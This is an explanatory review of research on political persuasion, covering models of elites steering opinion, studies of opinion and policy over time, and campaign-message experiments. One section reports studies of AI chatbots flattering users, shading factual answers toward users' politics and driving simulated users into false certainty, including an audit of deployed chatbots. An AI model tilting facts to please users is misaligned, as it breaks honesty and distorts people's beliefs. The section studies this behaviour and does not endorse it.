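The elite in the model knows exactly what persuasion costs and always achieves the level of support it aims for, but real campaigns miss their targets. If the result could be up to three points too high or too low, an elite that wanted to be certain of reaching 50% would aim for 53%. It could then no longer switch between policies for free, because each switch would require moving the public back across 50%. The elite would probably still have a reason to keep opinion closely divided, but it would no longer aim for an exactly even split.

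Opinion in the model also never fades, but real opinion often does, as it did in Druckman's health care experiment and in Britain after the 1975 referendum. If a 70% majority drifts back to 60% before the rival takes office, the money spent building it was wasted.

The convex cost is meant to reflect that it is much easier to win over a small group than a whole society. It also makes gradual persuasion less costly than sudden persuasion. Moving opinion by 20 points in one period costs 4, but moving it by five points in each of four periods costs only 1 in total. This saving is why the lone elite starts moving opinion before it changes its own mind. If costs rose in proportion to distance, it would wait until it wanted the other policy and then move support to 50%, so the public would still end up evenly divided, but later.

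The model has only one issue, and its citizens never choose who governs. The two elites take turns on a fixed schedule, so a leader who misjudges opinion can lose a policy but not his job. This leaves out the main way voters are supposed to discipline leaders. The model also makes the majority requirement too strict, since real governments can act against majority opinion on one issue and survive on others, as when Congress loosened immigration law in 1965. In a separate paper, Alonso and Câmara (2016) model an incumbent party that wants to win the next election and can affect what voters learn beforehand. The majority group's candidate is more likely to win when voters see more at stake between the two groups' policies, so an incumbent who backs that candidate has a reason to produce information that increases disagreement. This gives leaders another way to gain from division, and it doesn't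 require the majority to be small.

The citizens in Kunievsky's model don't notice that someone is trying to persuade them. *Persuading voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that, under simple majority rule, persuasion can leave most voters worse off even when they are alert to it. In this model, a politician decides what kind of public test or inquiry to hold, and voters know how she designed it and draw sensible conclusions from the result.

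Suppose three towns vote on a road. One of them will have to pay for it and will lose 3 points, while the other two will gain 1 point each. Nobody knows which town will pay, so each expects to lose a third of a point on average, and all three would vote no. A politician who wants the road then commissions an honest study of who will pay. Whatever the study finds, the two towns that do not have to pay vote yes, and the road is built. Before the results are known, every town therefore expects to be worse off with the study than without it. The politician did not lie, but she chose information that would always create a majority for the road. A unanimity rule would have stopped her, and Alonso and Câmara find conditions under which most voters would prefer unanimity, or another rule requiring more than a simple majority.

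Kunievsky's model has no independent media either, and the party out of power can't campaign. Kunievsky justifies this by assuming that whoever governs has much more influence over opinion. Newspapers and opposition parties would make persuasion harder, which the model could represent with a higher cost. But a free press should make it harder to win support with false claims than with true ones, and the model assigns both the same cost. Citizens who were hard to mislead but easy to inform would be much better off than the ones in the model.

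Finally, the costs in the example are invented. The example shows that an elite with cheap and reliable persuasion would have a reason to steer opinion, and that congruence would not reveal the steering, but it doesn't show how cheap persuasion is. If the true cost were 10,000x², the elite would gain from persuasion only when support was already between 48% and 52%, and the steering would hardly matter. Kunievsky cites experiments in which AI-written messages changed political views, but does not use them to estimate the cost.

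### Advice that fits the user's politics

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a different kind of influence, in which nobody is trying to win support for a policy. A person asks an AI system about a fact that matters to her, and the system has more information about it than she does. It aims both to be accurate and to make her feel well off, and the second aim gives it an incentive to tilt its answers toward what she would like to believe.

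The effect depends on whether users anticipate this tilt. Those who underestimate it mistake accommodation of their politics for information about the facts, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. Sophisticated users correct for the part of the tilt they can predict, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser because the answers depend less on the facts.

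Suppose a rise in the minimum wage will either destroy many jobs or not, and everyone thinks the two outcomes equally likely. An honest chatbot that knew the answer would give it. An accommodating chatbot always tells supporters of the rise that jobs are safe when they are, but also tells them so half the time when they aren't. Supporters then hear that jobs are safe 75% of the time rather than 50%. A naive supporter who hears this becomes certain it is true. A sophisticated one knows that a third of such answers are false, so she is only 67% confident. The chatbot has not misled her on average, but she learns less than she would have from an honest one.

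Opponents of the rise get the opposite treatment. If it will destroy many jobs, every opponent is told so, but only half of the supporters are. Naive supporters and opponents who start with the same beliefs about the facts and ask the same question can therefore become certain of opposite answers.

Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when someone's political preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions. This is the reverse of the usual worry about echo chambers, where people hear what they already think. It is probably because a supporter who already believes jobs are safe needs little reassurance, while one who suspects they aren't has more to gain from being told they are. Better-informed users receive more accurate and less slanted advice, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Greater sophistication helps people interpret answers but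 can make the answers worse.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show how this can build up over a long conversation. They simulated a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so its reply is misleading 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot that may report only true facts picks one that supports what she just said, if it can. When she is leaning the wrong way, at least one of the two supports her 64% of the time. Some simulated users became 99% confident of something false. This was less common when the chatbot couldn't invent evidence, and when users knew it might be flattering them,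 but neither safeguard eliminated it.

Some evidence suggests that real chatbots accommodate people's politics. *AI Pandering* reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users with various political outlooks, without stating their ideology. The chatbots adjusted how much they agreed with the user, and their confidence in factual claims, to fit the ideology they inferred. They moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Because the users were simulated, the audit shows that the chatbots changed their answers, but it doesn't show whether people believed them.

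An experiment found that flattering advice can still bring people's choices closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, sharing money with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, final choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together for those who chatted than for those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive choices further apart.

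This result is compatible with Egorov and Sonin's theory. They compare tilted advice with honest advice, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compare it with no advice, and a biased adviser who knows a lot can still be better than none. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, it brought people together less. Flattery therefore had an effect in the direction the theory predicts, but in this experiment the useful information in the answers outweighed it. The balance could be different for politics, since most of the tasks were not political and people may care more about being right when their own money is at stake.

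In Kunievsky's model, influence runs from the elite to the public, but in Egorov and Sonin's it starts with the user, whose politics shape the chatbot's answer. That answer then shapes her beliefs about the facts. Even if the company that runs the chatbot favours no policy, it has power over public opinion because it can decide how much weight the chatbot gives to pleasing users over accuracy.

Leaders could benefit too, even without controlling the chatbot. Voters who adopt their party's new position, as Danish Liberals did on early retirement, may now ask a chatbot whether the reform will help the public finances. If the chatbot accommodates their new preference, they will acquire factual beliefs that support it, and the position they took from a leader may last longer. Neither model includes this combination, but it would slow the fading of opinions that makes Kunievsky's large majorities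 hard to maintain.

Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to measure how much an AI system's answers depend on the facts. Researchers can't change the facts to see whether the answers change, so they would instead vary users' stated preferences and stated beliefs separately. An audit based on political outlooks can't easily do this, because someone playing a typical conservative or liberal usually expresses both the preferences and the beliefs that go with that outlook.

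## Records of opinion, policy and leaders' positions over time

In Kunievsky's model, leaders have a reason to steer public opinion, but the model doesn't estimate how much they do so. Political scientists have studied this by comparing decades of polls with the dates of laws, budgets and party announcements. Some look at how government policy followed public opinion, while others look at how voters' views followed what leaders said. Researchers have found strong connections in both directions.

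### Opinion first, policy later

Americans' views on many domestic issues tend to become more liberal or more conservative at the same time. The political scientist James Stimson combined these views into a single index called policy mood. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, compared changes in policy mood with later changes in how liberal policy was, using several measures for each of the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. Policy followed opinion in all four institutions and in the government as a whole.

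Policy can follow public opinion in two ways. Voters can elect different politicians, who then pass different laws. Or politicians already in office can anticipate how the public mood will affect the next election and adjust beforehand, which Stimson and colleagues call rational anticipation. The balance between the two varied by institution, as one would expect given that House members face voters every two years and Supreme Court justices never do.

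Both routes give citizens influence over policy, provided that the mood is their own. The analysis starts with mood, so it can't show whether a president helped create that mood.

### The public as thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied the opposite link, from policy back to opinion. Pollsters usually ask Americans whether the government spends too little or too much on something, not how many dollars it should spend. The answer depends on both what people want and what they already have:

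relative preference = preferred level of policy − actual level of policy

Someone who likes a room at 21 degrees will want more heat at 18, only a little more at 20, and less at 23. If the public works like this, support for more spending should fall when spending rises, even if nobody's ideal level has changed.

Wlezien tested this with the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, and federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage of people who thought the government spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. For each extra 1% that Congress appropriated for defence, after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. A 5% increase would therefore lower it by 13.5 points, for example from +10 to −3.5. He had only 15 years of data, but the estimate barely changed when he left out 1981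 and 1982, when defence appropriations grew fastest.

Americans responded much less to social spending. They mostly did not react to the separate budgets for cities, education, the environment and health, and reacted only somewhat to the welfare budget. They did respond to the total, and each 1% increase in social appropriations reduced net support by 0.18 points. Wlezien suggests that people learn only the general direction of spending, such as that President Reagan cut social programmes, because news about individual budgets is scarce. Better-educated people responded more to social spending, while people at all levels of education responded to defence spending.

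These results are awkward for anyone who believes that leaders can make the public want whatever they enact. If they could, net support for more defence spending would not have fallen as the budget grew. But the thermostat pattern is compatible with a lot of persuasion. Suppose a government raises spending by 10 units and persuades the public to want 4 units more than before. The gap between what people want and what they have still shrinks by 6 units, so they will ask for less. If persuasion moves the public's preferred level by a fraction m of the change in policy, then:

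change in relative preference = (m − 1) × change in policy

This is negative whenever m is below 1. The thermostat therefore rules out a public that fully follows its government, but not one that mostly follows it.

Leaders may also have influenced how much defence spending the public wanted. Wlezien could not observe this preference, so his thermostat model used people's dislike of the Soviet Union to indicate how threatened they felt. When net dislike rose by 10 points, net support for more defence spending rose by 6.6 points that year and another 6 the next. If a president's speeches had caused some of that dislike, the model would record a change in what the public wanted without identifying the speeches as a cause.

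The thermostatic model also does not describe all issues. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply it to issues that divide the parties, which are most of the issues pollsters ask about. They use a different model for issues of cultural change, where opinion moves in one direction for a long time as society's values shift.

### Whose opinion does policy follow?

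Mood and net support describe the public as a whole. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) asked whether the government responds more to some citizens than to others. They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of 43 interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

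Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support for a policy, considered on its own, was a good predictor of whether it was adopted. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of support raised the estimated chance of adoption by 64 percentage points. When they also accounted for affluent citizens' support and interest groups' positions, that estimate fell to 3 points. From this, they argue that ordinary Americans mostly get what they want when richer people want it too.

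The separate influence of the two groups is hard to estimate because they nearly always want the same things. Support at the 50th income percentile has a correlation of 0.94 with support at the 90th, so the estimate depends on the few policies where they differ. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%.

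The political scientist Peter Enns has disputed the finding for more than a decade. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he argues that even where the two groups' levels of support differ, policy ends up about where it would if the government listened to the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen because the proposals that middle-income people like best are usually also the ones the affluent like best. Gilens answered that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns replied that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. He calculated that if middle-income people had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different.

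Counting outcomes this way makes inequality look small, which may be misleading if those 20 policies were important. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, raises a more serious objection to Gilens's method. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had also looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points, and this restriction can make a group with real influence look powerless.

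As a hypothetical example, divide proposals into those the affluent support more than the poor do and those the poor support more. Suppose 40% of the first set and 25% of the second become law, and average support among the poor is 35% for the first set and 60% for the second. Suppose also that within each set, proposals with more support from the poor are more likely to pass. If a researcher pools the two sets, this relationship can disappear, an effect known as Simpson's paradox, because the proposals the poor support most come mainly from the set that passes less often. Pooling also exaggerates the influence of the affluent, because their support is highest in the set that passes more often.

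Enns simulated a government in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, 0.164 each in the units of his statistical model. From the simulated data, Gilens's method estimated −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens got from the real data. When Enns adjusted the real data for the different passage rates of the two sets, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. He also notes that the same method, applied to other groups, implies that the government ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades, which is hard to believe.

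A defender of Gilens could reply that adjusting for the higher passage rate of proposals the affluent like more removes the very advantage he was looking for. Enns considers this possibility and finds the evidence inconclusive. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. The cut counts as a proposal the affluent liked more, but most of them opposed it, so a better chance of passing would hardly have benefited them. Large companies or billionaires may have wanted such policies, but the views of people at the 90th income percentile are a poor guide to what billionaires want. That percentile corresponded to a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

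Gilens and Page's main analysis used all 1,779 questions, so this problem does not affect it in the same way. But Enns shows that its results are sensitive to its assumption about how strongly polling errors are correlated across income groups.

He doesn't claim to have shown that the poor have equal influence. When he simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, his adjusted method still produced estimates of 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. The figures were nearly the same when the simulated government listened only to the poor. The groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show which group the government follows.

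Enns therefore treats the public as a whole. With public support and interest-group positions on scales from 0 to 1, his estimates are 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. These estimates are reasonable evidence that more popular proposals are more likely to become law, even allowing for organised interests.

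Neither side of the dispute measures what politicians wanted or what they had told the public before the poll. This affects how to interpret the 0.94 correlation between the opinions of middle-income and affluent Americans, who may have the same needs, hear the same news or follow the same leaders. If the affluent persuaded everyone else, Gilens and Page would be right to attribute the shared opinion to the affluent. But if the groups reached the same view separately, controlling for affluent Americans' opinions could hide the middle class's influence.

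### A stable and sensible public

Page also co-wrote the best-known case for trusting public opinion. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice in the same words across half a century. On more than half of them, the public's answers did not change significantly. According to Wlezien's summary, their other main findings were that opinion often changed in understandable ways and that different groups of Americans tended to move in the same direction when it did.

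If random errors in individual answers cancel out, the public's overall answer reflects people's more lasting needs and values. When that answer changes, it is probably because something in the world has changed, such as unemployment or a foreign threat.

This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders can mould public opinion at will. Presidents of both parties spent those decades trying to change people's minds. If each could have moved opinion halfway to his own position, as a k of 0.5 implies, polls should have swung widely whenever the White House changed hands. Opinion also changed in parallel across different groups. If people had mainly copied their own party's leaders, groups that favour different parties should have moved apart whenever the leaders did. Wlezien's defence results also fit this picture of a sensible public, since people at every level of education noticed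 when the budget grew and adjusted what they asked for.

Druckman's reply about errors that do not cancel out applies here, because a message that reaches everyone can move the whole average. Stability can also result from two strong influences that offset each other. If one party moves its 40% of voters up by 15 points and its rival moves another 40% down by 15, average opinion will not change. Groups will also move in parallel if they hear the same misleading report. Page and Shapiro knew this and described cases, especially in foreign policy, in which officials had misled the public. They argued that people respond sensibly to the information they receive. But sensible people can still support a war for false reasons, and Bartels argued in Boston Review that many did so over Iraq.

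Their evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that the public is gullible than against the idea that the government influences it. Their data also end around 1990, when Democrats and Republicans were closer together than they are now.

### Do voters change leaders or change their views?

Suppose a poll finds that most of a party's voters agree with its policy on pensions. They may have chosen the party because of the policy, which would give them a form of control, or they may have adopted the policy because they liked the party. A single poll can't distinguish these cases, but a panel survey, which interviews the same people several times, can show whether their choice of party or their opinion of the policy changed.

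Gabriel Lenz used panels in this way in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). One of his cases is the 2000 American presidential election. George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, which fund public pensions, in the stock market. Al Gore opposed the idea, and both campaigned on the issue. By election day, voters' views on the proposal matched their choice of candidate more closely than before.

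If people had been choosing a candidate on this issue, those who already liked the proposal should have moved toward Bush during the campaign. Lenz found little sign of this. Instead, people who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. He found much the same in most of his other cases, across several countries and issues. Voters did judge leaders on performance, particularly on the economy, and changed their opinions of them accordingly. They may therefore keep some control over results even when they let leaders choose the policies.

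Lenz's method is less suited to issues on which voters sorted themselves into parties long ago. Someone who left a party over abortion in the 1980s would appear only as a supporter of her new party in a panel that began in 2000. In *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, Carsey and Layman (2006) found in American panels that people who knew that the parties differed on an issue and thought it important sometimes changed party to fit their views, while those who thought it less important were more likely to change their views to fit their party.

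In most campaigns, voters gradually learn positions that leaders already hold. A party's reversal is a clearer test of leaders' influence, but reversals are rare and researchers usually start too late to measure opinion beforehand, as Slothuus and Bisgaard point out. Their Danish panel had five rounds of interviews around two reversals by the centre-right, one on early retirement and one on cutting the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two. *How Powerful are Political Parties in Shaping Public Opinion*, a conference paper on the same events, describes the changes as sharp and unexpected.

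The panel followed the same people over time, so an inflow of voters who already agreed with the new policy can't explain the 15-point effect. In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, Slothuus and Petersen used six rounds of interviews from 2010–11. They found that the shifts in opinion were as large as those in experiments and pushed supporters of different parties further apart.

Voters can follow their parties without becoming more divided. According to Aarhus University, Slothuus suggested during the coronavirus pandemic that broad agreement among the Danish parties had helped prevent the kind of split seen in the United States.

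But the Danish parties chose when to reverse their policies, and may have done so only when they expected their voters to follow. A party that expects its voters to resist will often keep its old policy, which leaves researchers no reversal to study. The typical reversal they observe may therefore persuade more voters than a reversal on a randomly chosen issue would.

### Presidents who polled in order to persuade

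Polls and dates do not show why a leader consulted the public. For *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro looked for the reasons in interviews with officials and in White House records. Their main case was President Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994. They found that Clinton and his advisers had based the plan's main features largely on their own goals and on policy advice. The White House then used polls and focus groups to choose the language and arguments most likely to win people over. Jacobs and Shapiro called this "crafted talk".

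Jacobs and Shapiro concluded that politicians who commission a lot of polls often want to follow their own or their party's preferences without losing votes for it at the next election, and that changing public opinion is one way to do so. The title of their book is meant to correct many Americans' assumption that such politicians must be following the polls.

Clinton's campaign also shows that leaders can try to shape opinion and fail. Support for his plan fell as opponents campaigned against it, and Congress never passed it. The White House records are good evidence of what officials were trying to do, and they show what leaders wanted before the public had responded, which Gilens and Page's data do not. They can't be used to estimate k, because they don't show what Americans would have thought if the White House had said nothing.

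### Anticipation, shared events and the calendar

With long enough records, a researcher can check whether past changes in opinion help predict changes in policy, and whether past policy helps predict opinion. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, but it only tests whether one helps forecast the other. People pick up umbrellas before it rains, so umbrellas help predict rain but do not cause it.

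Rational anticipation causes the same problem in politics. A senator who expects voters to turn against a war next year may vote against it now. If he is right, the polls will change after his vote and the public will seem to have followed him, although he was responding to what he thought voters would want. When a leader campaigns for his own plan before acting on it, opinion changes first, and he seems to have followed the public.

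Events can also change both public opinion and policy. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Congress's largest increases in defence spending in Wlezien's data came in 1981 and 1982. Voters may have pressed Congress to act, voters and legislators may each have reacted to the invasion, or politicians may have persuaded voters that the invasion called for a bigger army. In all three cases, public support for defence spending could have risen before the budget did. A researcher can include a measure of the Soviet threat, as Wlezien did, but if that measure comes from a poll, leaders may have influenced the answers too.

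The choice of dates affects whether the public or policy seems to lead. Hartley and Russett found in 1992 that the public did not adjust its preferences to defence spending. Wlezien, who found that it did, traced part of the disagreement to their use of yearly averages. Most of the public's reaction to a defence budget was already visible in December, just after Congress had decided on it. Averaging a year's polls mixed opinions from before and after the decision. In Wlezien's view, this hid the public's reaction to policy and exaggerated how closely policy followed the public.

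The Danish reversals avoid some of these problems because they were sudden and the interviews were close together. A party might still have sensed that its voters were about to change their minds and switched just before they did. It would be a strange coincidence if this had happened twice, with no similar change among supporters of the other parties. But to rule it out, researchers would have to choose at random which voters hear that their party has switched.

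## Experiments with politicians' statements and campaign messages

Randomly choosing who gets a politician's message removes the doubts about timing, but the message can still fail. A voter may throw a letter away unread, read it and disagree, or agree but have something else in mind when a pollster calls. These failures correspond to the stages of receiving, accepting and sampling that the political scientist John Zaller described in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). They help explain why some experiments find that politicians move opinion easily and others find almost no effect.

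### From message to survey answer

In Zaller's model, an opinion is a collection of considerations, or reasons to favour or oppose something. People who follow politics receive more considerations but also reject more, because they are more likely to notice when an argument conflicts with their values or comes from the other party. People who ignore politics receive few considerations and accept most of them.

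The people who change their minds most are therefore often those who pay moderate attention to politics. Suppose a governor campaigns for a road toll. People who ignore politics have a 10% chance of hearing her case and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do, so she wins over 8% of them. For people who pay moderate attention, both chances are 50%, so she wins over 25%. Close followers of politics have a 90% chance of hearing her case but only a 10% chance of accepting it, so she wins over 9%.

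Sampling happens when someone is asked for an opinion. Most people have no ready-made answer, so they use the considerations that come to mind first. If a driver has accepted three reasons to support the toll and one to oppose it, and answers with whichever occurs to her, she will support it 75% of the time. A leaflet that reminds her of her reason to oppose the toll can change her answer that evening without teaching her anything, and the effect will fade as she forgets the leaflet.

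The model also covers disagreement among leaders. If all the main parties back the toll, attentive voters will hear the most arguments for it and have little reason to resist. If the parties split, attentive voters on each side will accept their own party's arguments and reject the other's, and their opinions will diverge. Disagreement limits what any one leader can do, but voters still get their considerations from leaders.

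Survey experiments skip the first stage because researchers show the message to every participant, while field experiments include it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that this difference matters for AI too. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but only among people who had taken part in a conversation.

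### Letters from eight legislators

In 2013 and 2014, eight Democratic legislators from one Midwestern state let Broockman and Butler randomly choose which constituents would learn the legislators' positions from official letters. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) reports the results, which bear on three accounts of how voters react to a politician who disagrees with them. Voters might keep their opinion and think less of her, change their opinion if she gives good reasons, or adopt her position without needing reasons.

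The researchers chose issues on which each legislator's position was likely to be unpopular in the district, then surveyed voters about those issues. Each letter covered only issues on which its recipient disagreed with the legislator or had no opinion. A week after the letters arrived, callers asked voters for their views again in what looked like an unrelated survey.

The first experiment involved one legislator and 1,146 voters, about half of whom got a letter from him. A second round of calls reached 395 of the voters. More than half of the letter group remembered getting mail from him that year, compared with 20% of the others, some of whom must have misremembered or been thinking of other mail. People who got a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue it discussed.

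In the second experiment, seven more legislators wrote to constituents about 17 issues, including the minimum wage, school vouchers and marijuana. One group got a letter that only introduced the legislator and described her services. A second group's letter added her position and a vague assertion in its favour, such as that a state-run pension plan would have "a positive impact on the lives of many" residents. A third group's letter gave the same position but supported it with specific reasons. For the pension plan, these were that the existing plan for government workers was solvent and successful, and that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings.

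The short letter moved opinion by 0.039 on a scale where 0 means disagreeing with the legislator, 0.5 means undecided and 1 means agreeing. The long one moved it by 0.022, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two letters. Broockman and Butler conclude that voters often defer to politicians. But many recipients may not have read the longer argument, and the experiment can't show whether it would have persuaded those who didn't. Broockman and Butler answer that this would still fit their account, since people changed their views without considering the reasons.

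All of these voters started at 0 or 0.5, so the short letter moved them roughly 4–8% of the way to the legislator's position. That puts k in the earlier formula at roughly 0.04–0.08, far below the 0.5 or so for Danish Liberals. A main reason is probably that few people absorbed what the letter said. It raised the share who could correctly name the legislator's position by only 11 percentage points. If the letter worked only on people who learned her position from it, it may have moved them by as much as 0.36. The true figure is probably lower, because some of them would have guessed her position anyway.

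In the second experiment, voters who learned that their legislator disagreed with them also rated her no lower than voters who got the letter about her services. The data rule out an average drop of more than about three points on a 100-point scale. This is a problem for any theory in which fear of losing support keeps politicians close to public opinion. But it doesn't show that unpopular positions are safe in an election, because nobody in the experiment attacked the legislator for them.

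Butler expected larger effects from better-known politicians such as the president, according to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014). But voters have stronger feelings about presidents, which could lead them to resist a president's position as well as defer to it.

### A president on both sides of an issue

A voter who adopts her legislator's position may do so because it suits her values and she hadn't thought of it before. Donald Trump's statements made it possible to test this, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on some issues, such as the minimum wage. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some survey participants about his liberal statements and others about his conservative ones, then compared their opinions with those of people who heard neither.

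The people most likely to follow Trump in either direction were strong Republicans, those who approved of him, those who knew little about politics and those who called themselves conservative. Zaller's model predicts the result for people with little political knowledge, who are less likely to notice that a liberal proposal conflicts with their other views. The result for conservatives is more surprising, since someone who moves left because Trump did is not applying conservative principles. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideology does. A later paper, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, notes that Barber and Pope also found an effect of Barack Obama's positions on Democrats, though the evidence was stronger for Trump.

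These Republicans weren't necessarily foolish if they trusted Trump's judgement more than their own on complicated issues. But many of them would have followed him if he had taken the opposite position, so a researcher can't assume that he backed a policy because they wanted it.

The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary life. Everyone in the treated groups received the cue, nobody replied to it, and participants gave their opinions soon afterwards.

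### Advertisements and canvassers

A typical American congressional campaign spends almost half its budget on television advertisements, according to research cited by Hewitt et al. (2024). The effect on each viewer is small. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign while it was under way. They ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks with 34,000 people, who watched either one or two campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement.

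On average, an advertisement changed how favourably people rated its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. It changed the share intending to vote for the target by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Coppock and colleagues found little support for many scholars' suspicion that small averages like these hide large effects on particular voters. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and the results were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in closely contested states and safe ones.

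The advertisements may still have differed enough in their effects to matter to a campaign. The estimated standard deviation of their effects on voting was two points, nearly three times the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one advertisement in six would have gained more than 2.7 points, and more than a third would have helped the wrong candidate. The estimate is uncertain, and the differences could have been due to chance. But Hewitt et al. found that campaigns can use experiments to identify the more persuasive advertisements, which are hard to pick out in advance. This mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show those advertisements widely.

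Advertisements have even less effect in the field, near an election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments and similar studies of American campaigns. Most tested mail, phone calls or canvassing, and a few tested television, radio or online advertising. Where possible, the estimates are for people the campaign reached, so unopened letters and unanswered doors don't explain the results. The 95% interval is the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data.

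| Type of election and timing | Average effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

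Late in a general election, a campaign persuades about one in every 800 people it contacts, and at best about one in 175. Earlier contact often seems to work, but the effect disappears before election day. The sampling stage would predict this fading if early messages mostly bring a consideration to mind for a while. The evidence for primaries is weaker than the high average suggests, because the interval includes zero.

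Few of these studies had measured face-to-face persuasion precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Six took place in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. The average effect was again zero, even though these voters had clearly received the message.

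If rival campaigns' messages cancelled each other out, that would explain why a campaign's total spending seems to achieve little, but not these results. A rival doesn't know which voters the researchers assigned to a canvasser, so it can't single them out for a reply. Another possible explanation is that voters had already heard so many messages that one more made no difference. Most people in the canvassing studies had no other visit from a canvasser, but they had seen months of news coverage, so the canvasser may have had little new to tell them.

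Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found a similarly small effect on actual votes. They randomised digital advertisements, which appeared more than 1.1 million times, and compared the Democratic share of the vote across precincts. Small effects can still decide a close election if one side advertises much more than the other.

### Policies are easier to sell than candidates

Short letters from little-known legislators raised agreement on policies by three to seven points among people who did not already agree. American campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and the ballot shows no party labels, gain about three points. A leader's cue may therefore not be much stronger than other campaign messages about policy. The letters seem to have had a larger effect than professionally made presidential advertisements, but the advertisements and canvassers were mostly trying to change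 votes rather than opinions about policies.

Votes in general elections are harder to change because the ballot already shows each candidate's party. A Republican who learns something good about a Democratic candidate still knows the candidate is a Democrat, and by now she probably agrees with her own party on most issues. She has also heard most of the arguments by October. But she may have heard nothing about a state pension plan, so the position of a legislator she broadly trusts is useful information.

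Leaders have other advantages that a single letter doesn't capture. A president's position reaches his supporters for free through the news, and they may hear it many times. Campaigns have to pay for each contact, and the people they reach are often inclined to distrust the sender.

Leaders may thus find it easier to win support for their policies than to win over people who want them out of office. This fits Gabriel Lenz's finding, from election panel surveys, that voters adopt their preferred candidate's policies but judge leaders on results. Voters keep some control over who governs, but politicians gain freedom to choose policies first and persuade their own supporters afterwards.

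That freedom has at least one limit. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could change votes when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side spent heavily to find the voters who would object. The legislators in the letter experiments faced no such opponent. Competition may therefore constrain politicians even though the average piece of campaign mail persuades nobody.

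### When somebody answers back

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing messages affect opinion. In one experiment, about a hate group's request to hold a rally, some participants read an appeal to free speech, some read an appeal to public safety, and some read both. Either appeal alone moved opinion in the expected direction. When people read two strong appeals on opposite sides, their average opinion was close to that of people who had read neither. When they read a strong appeal and a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one made little difference.

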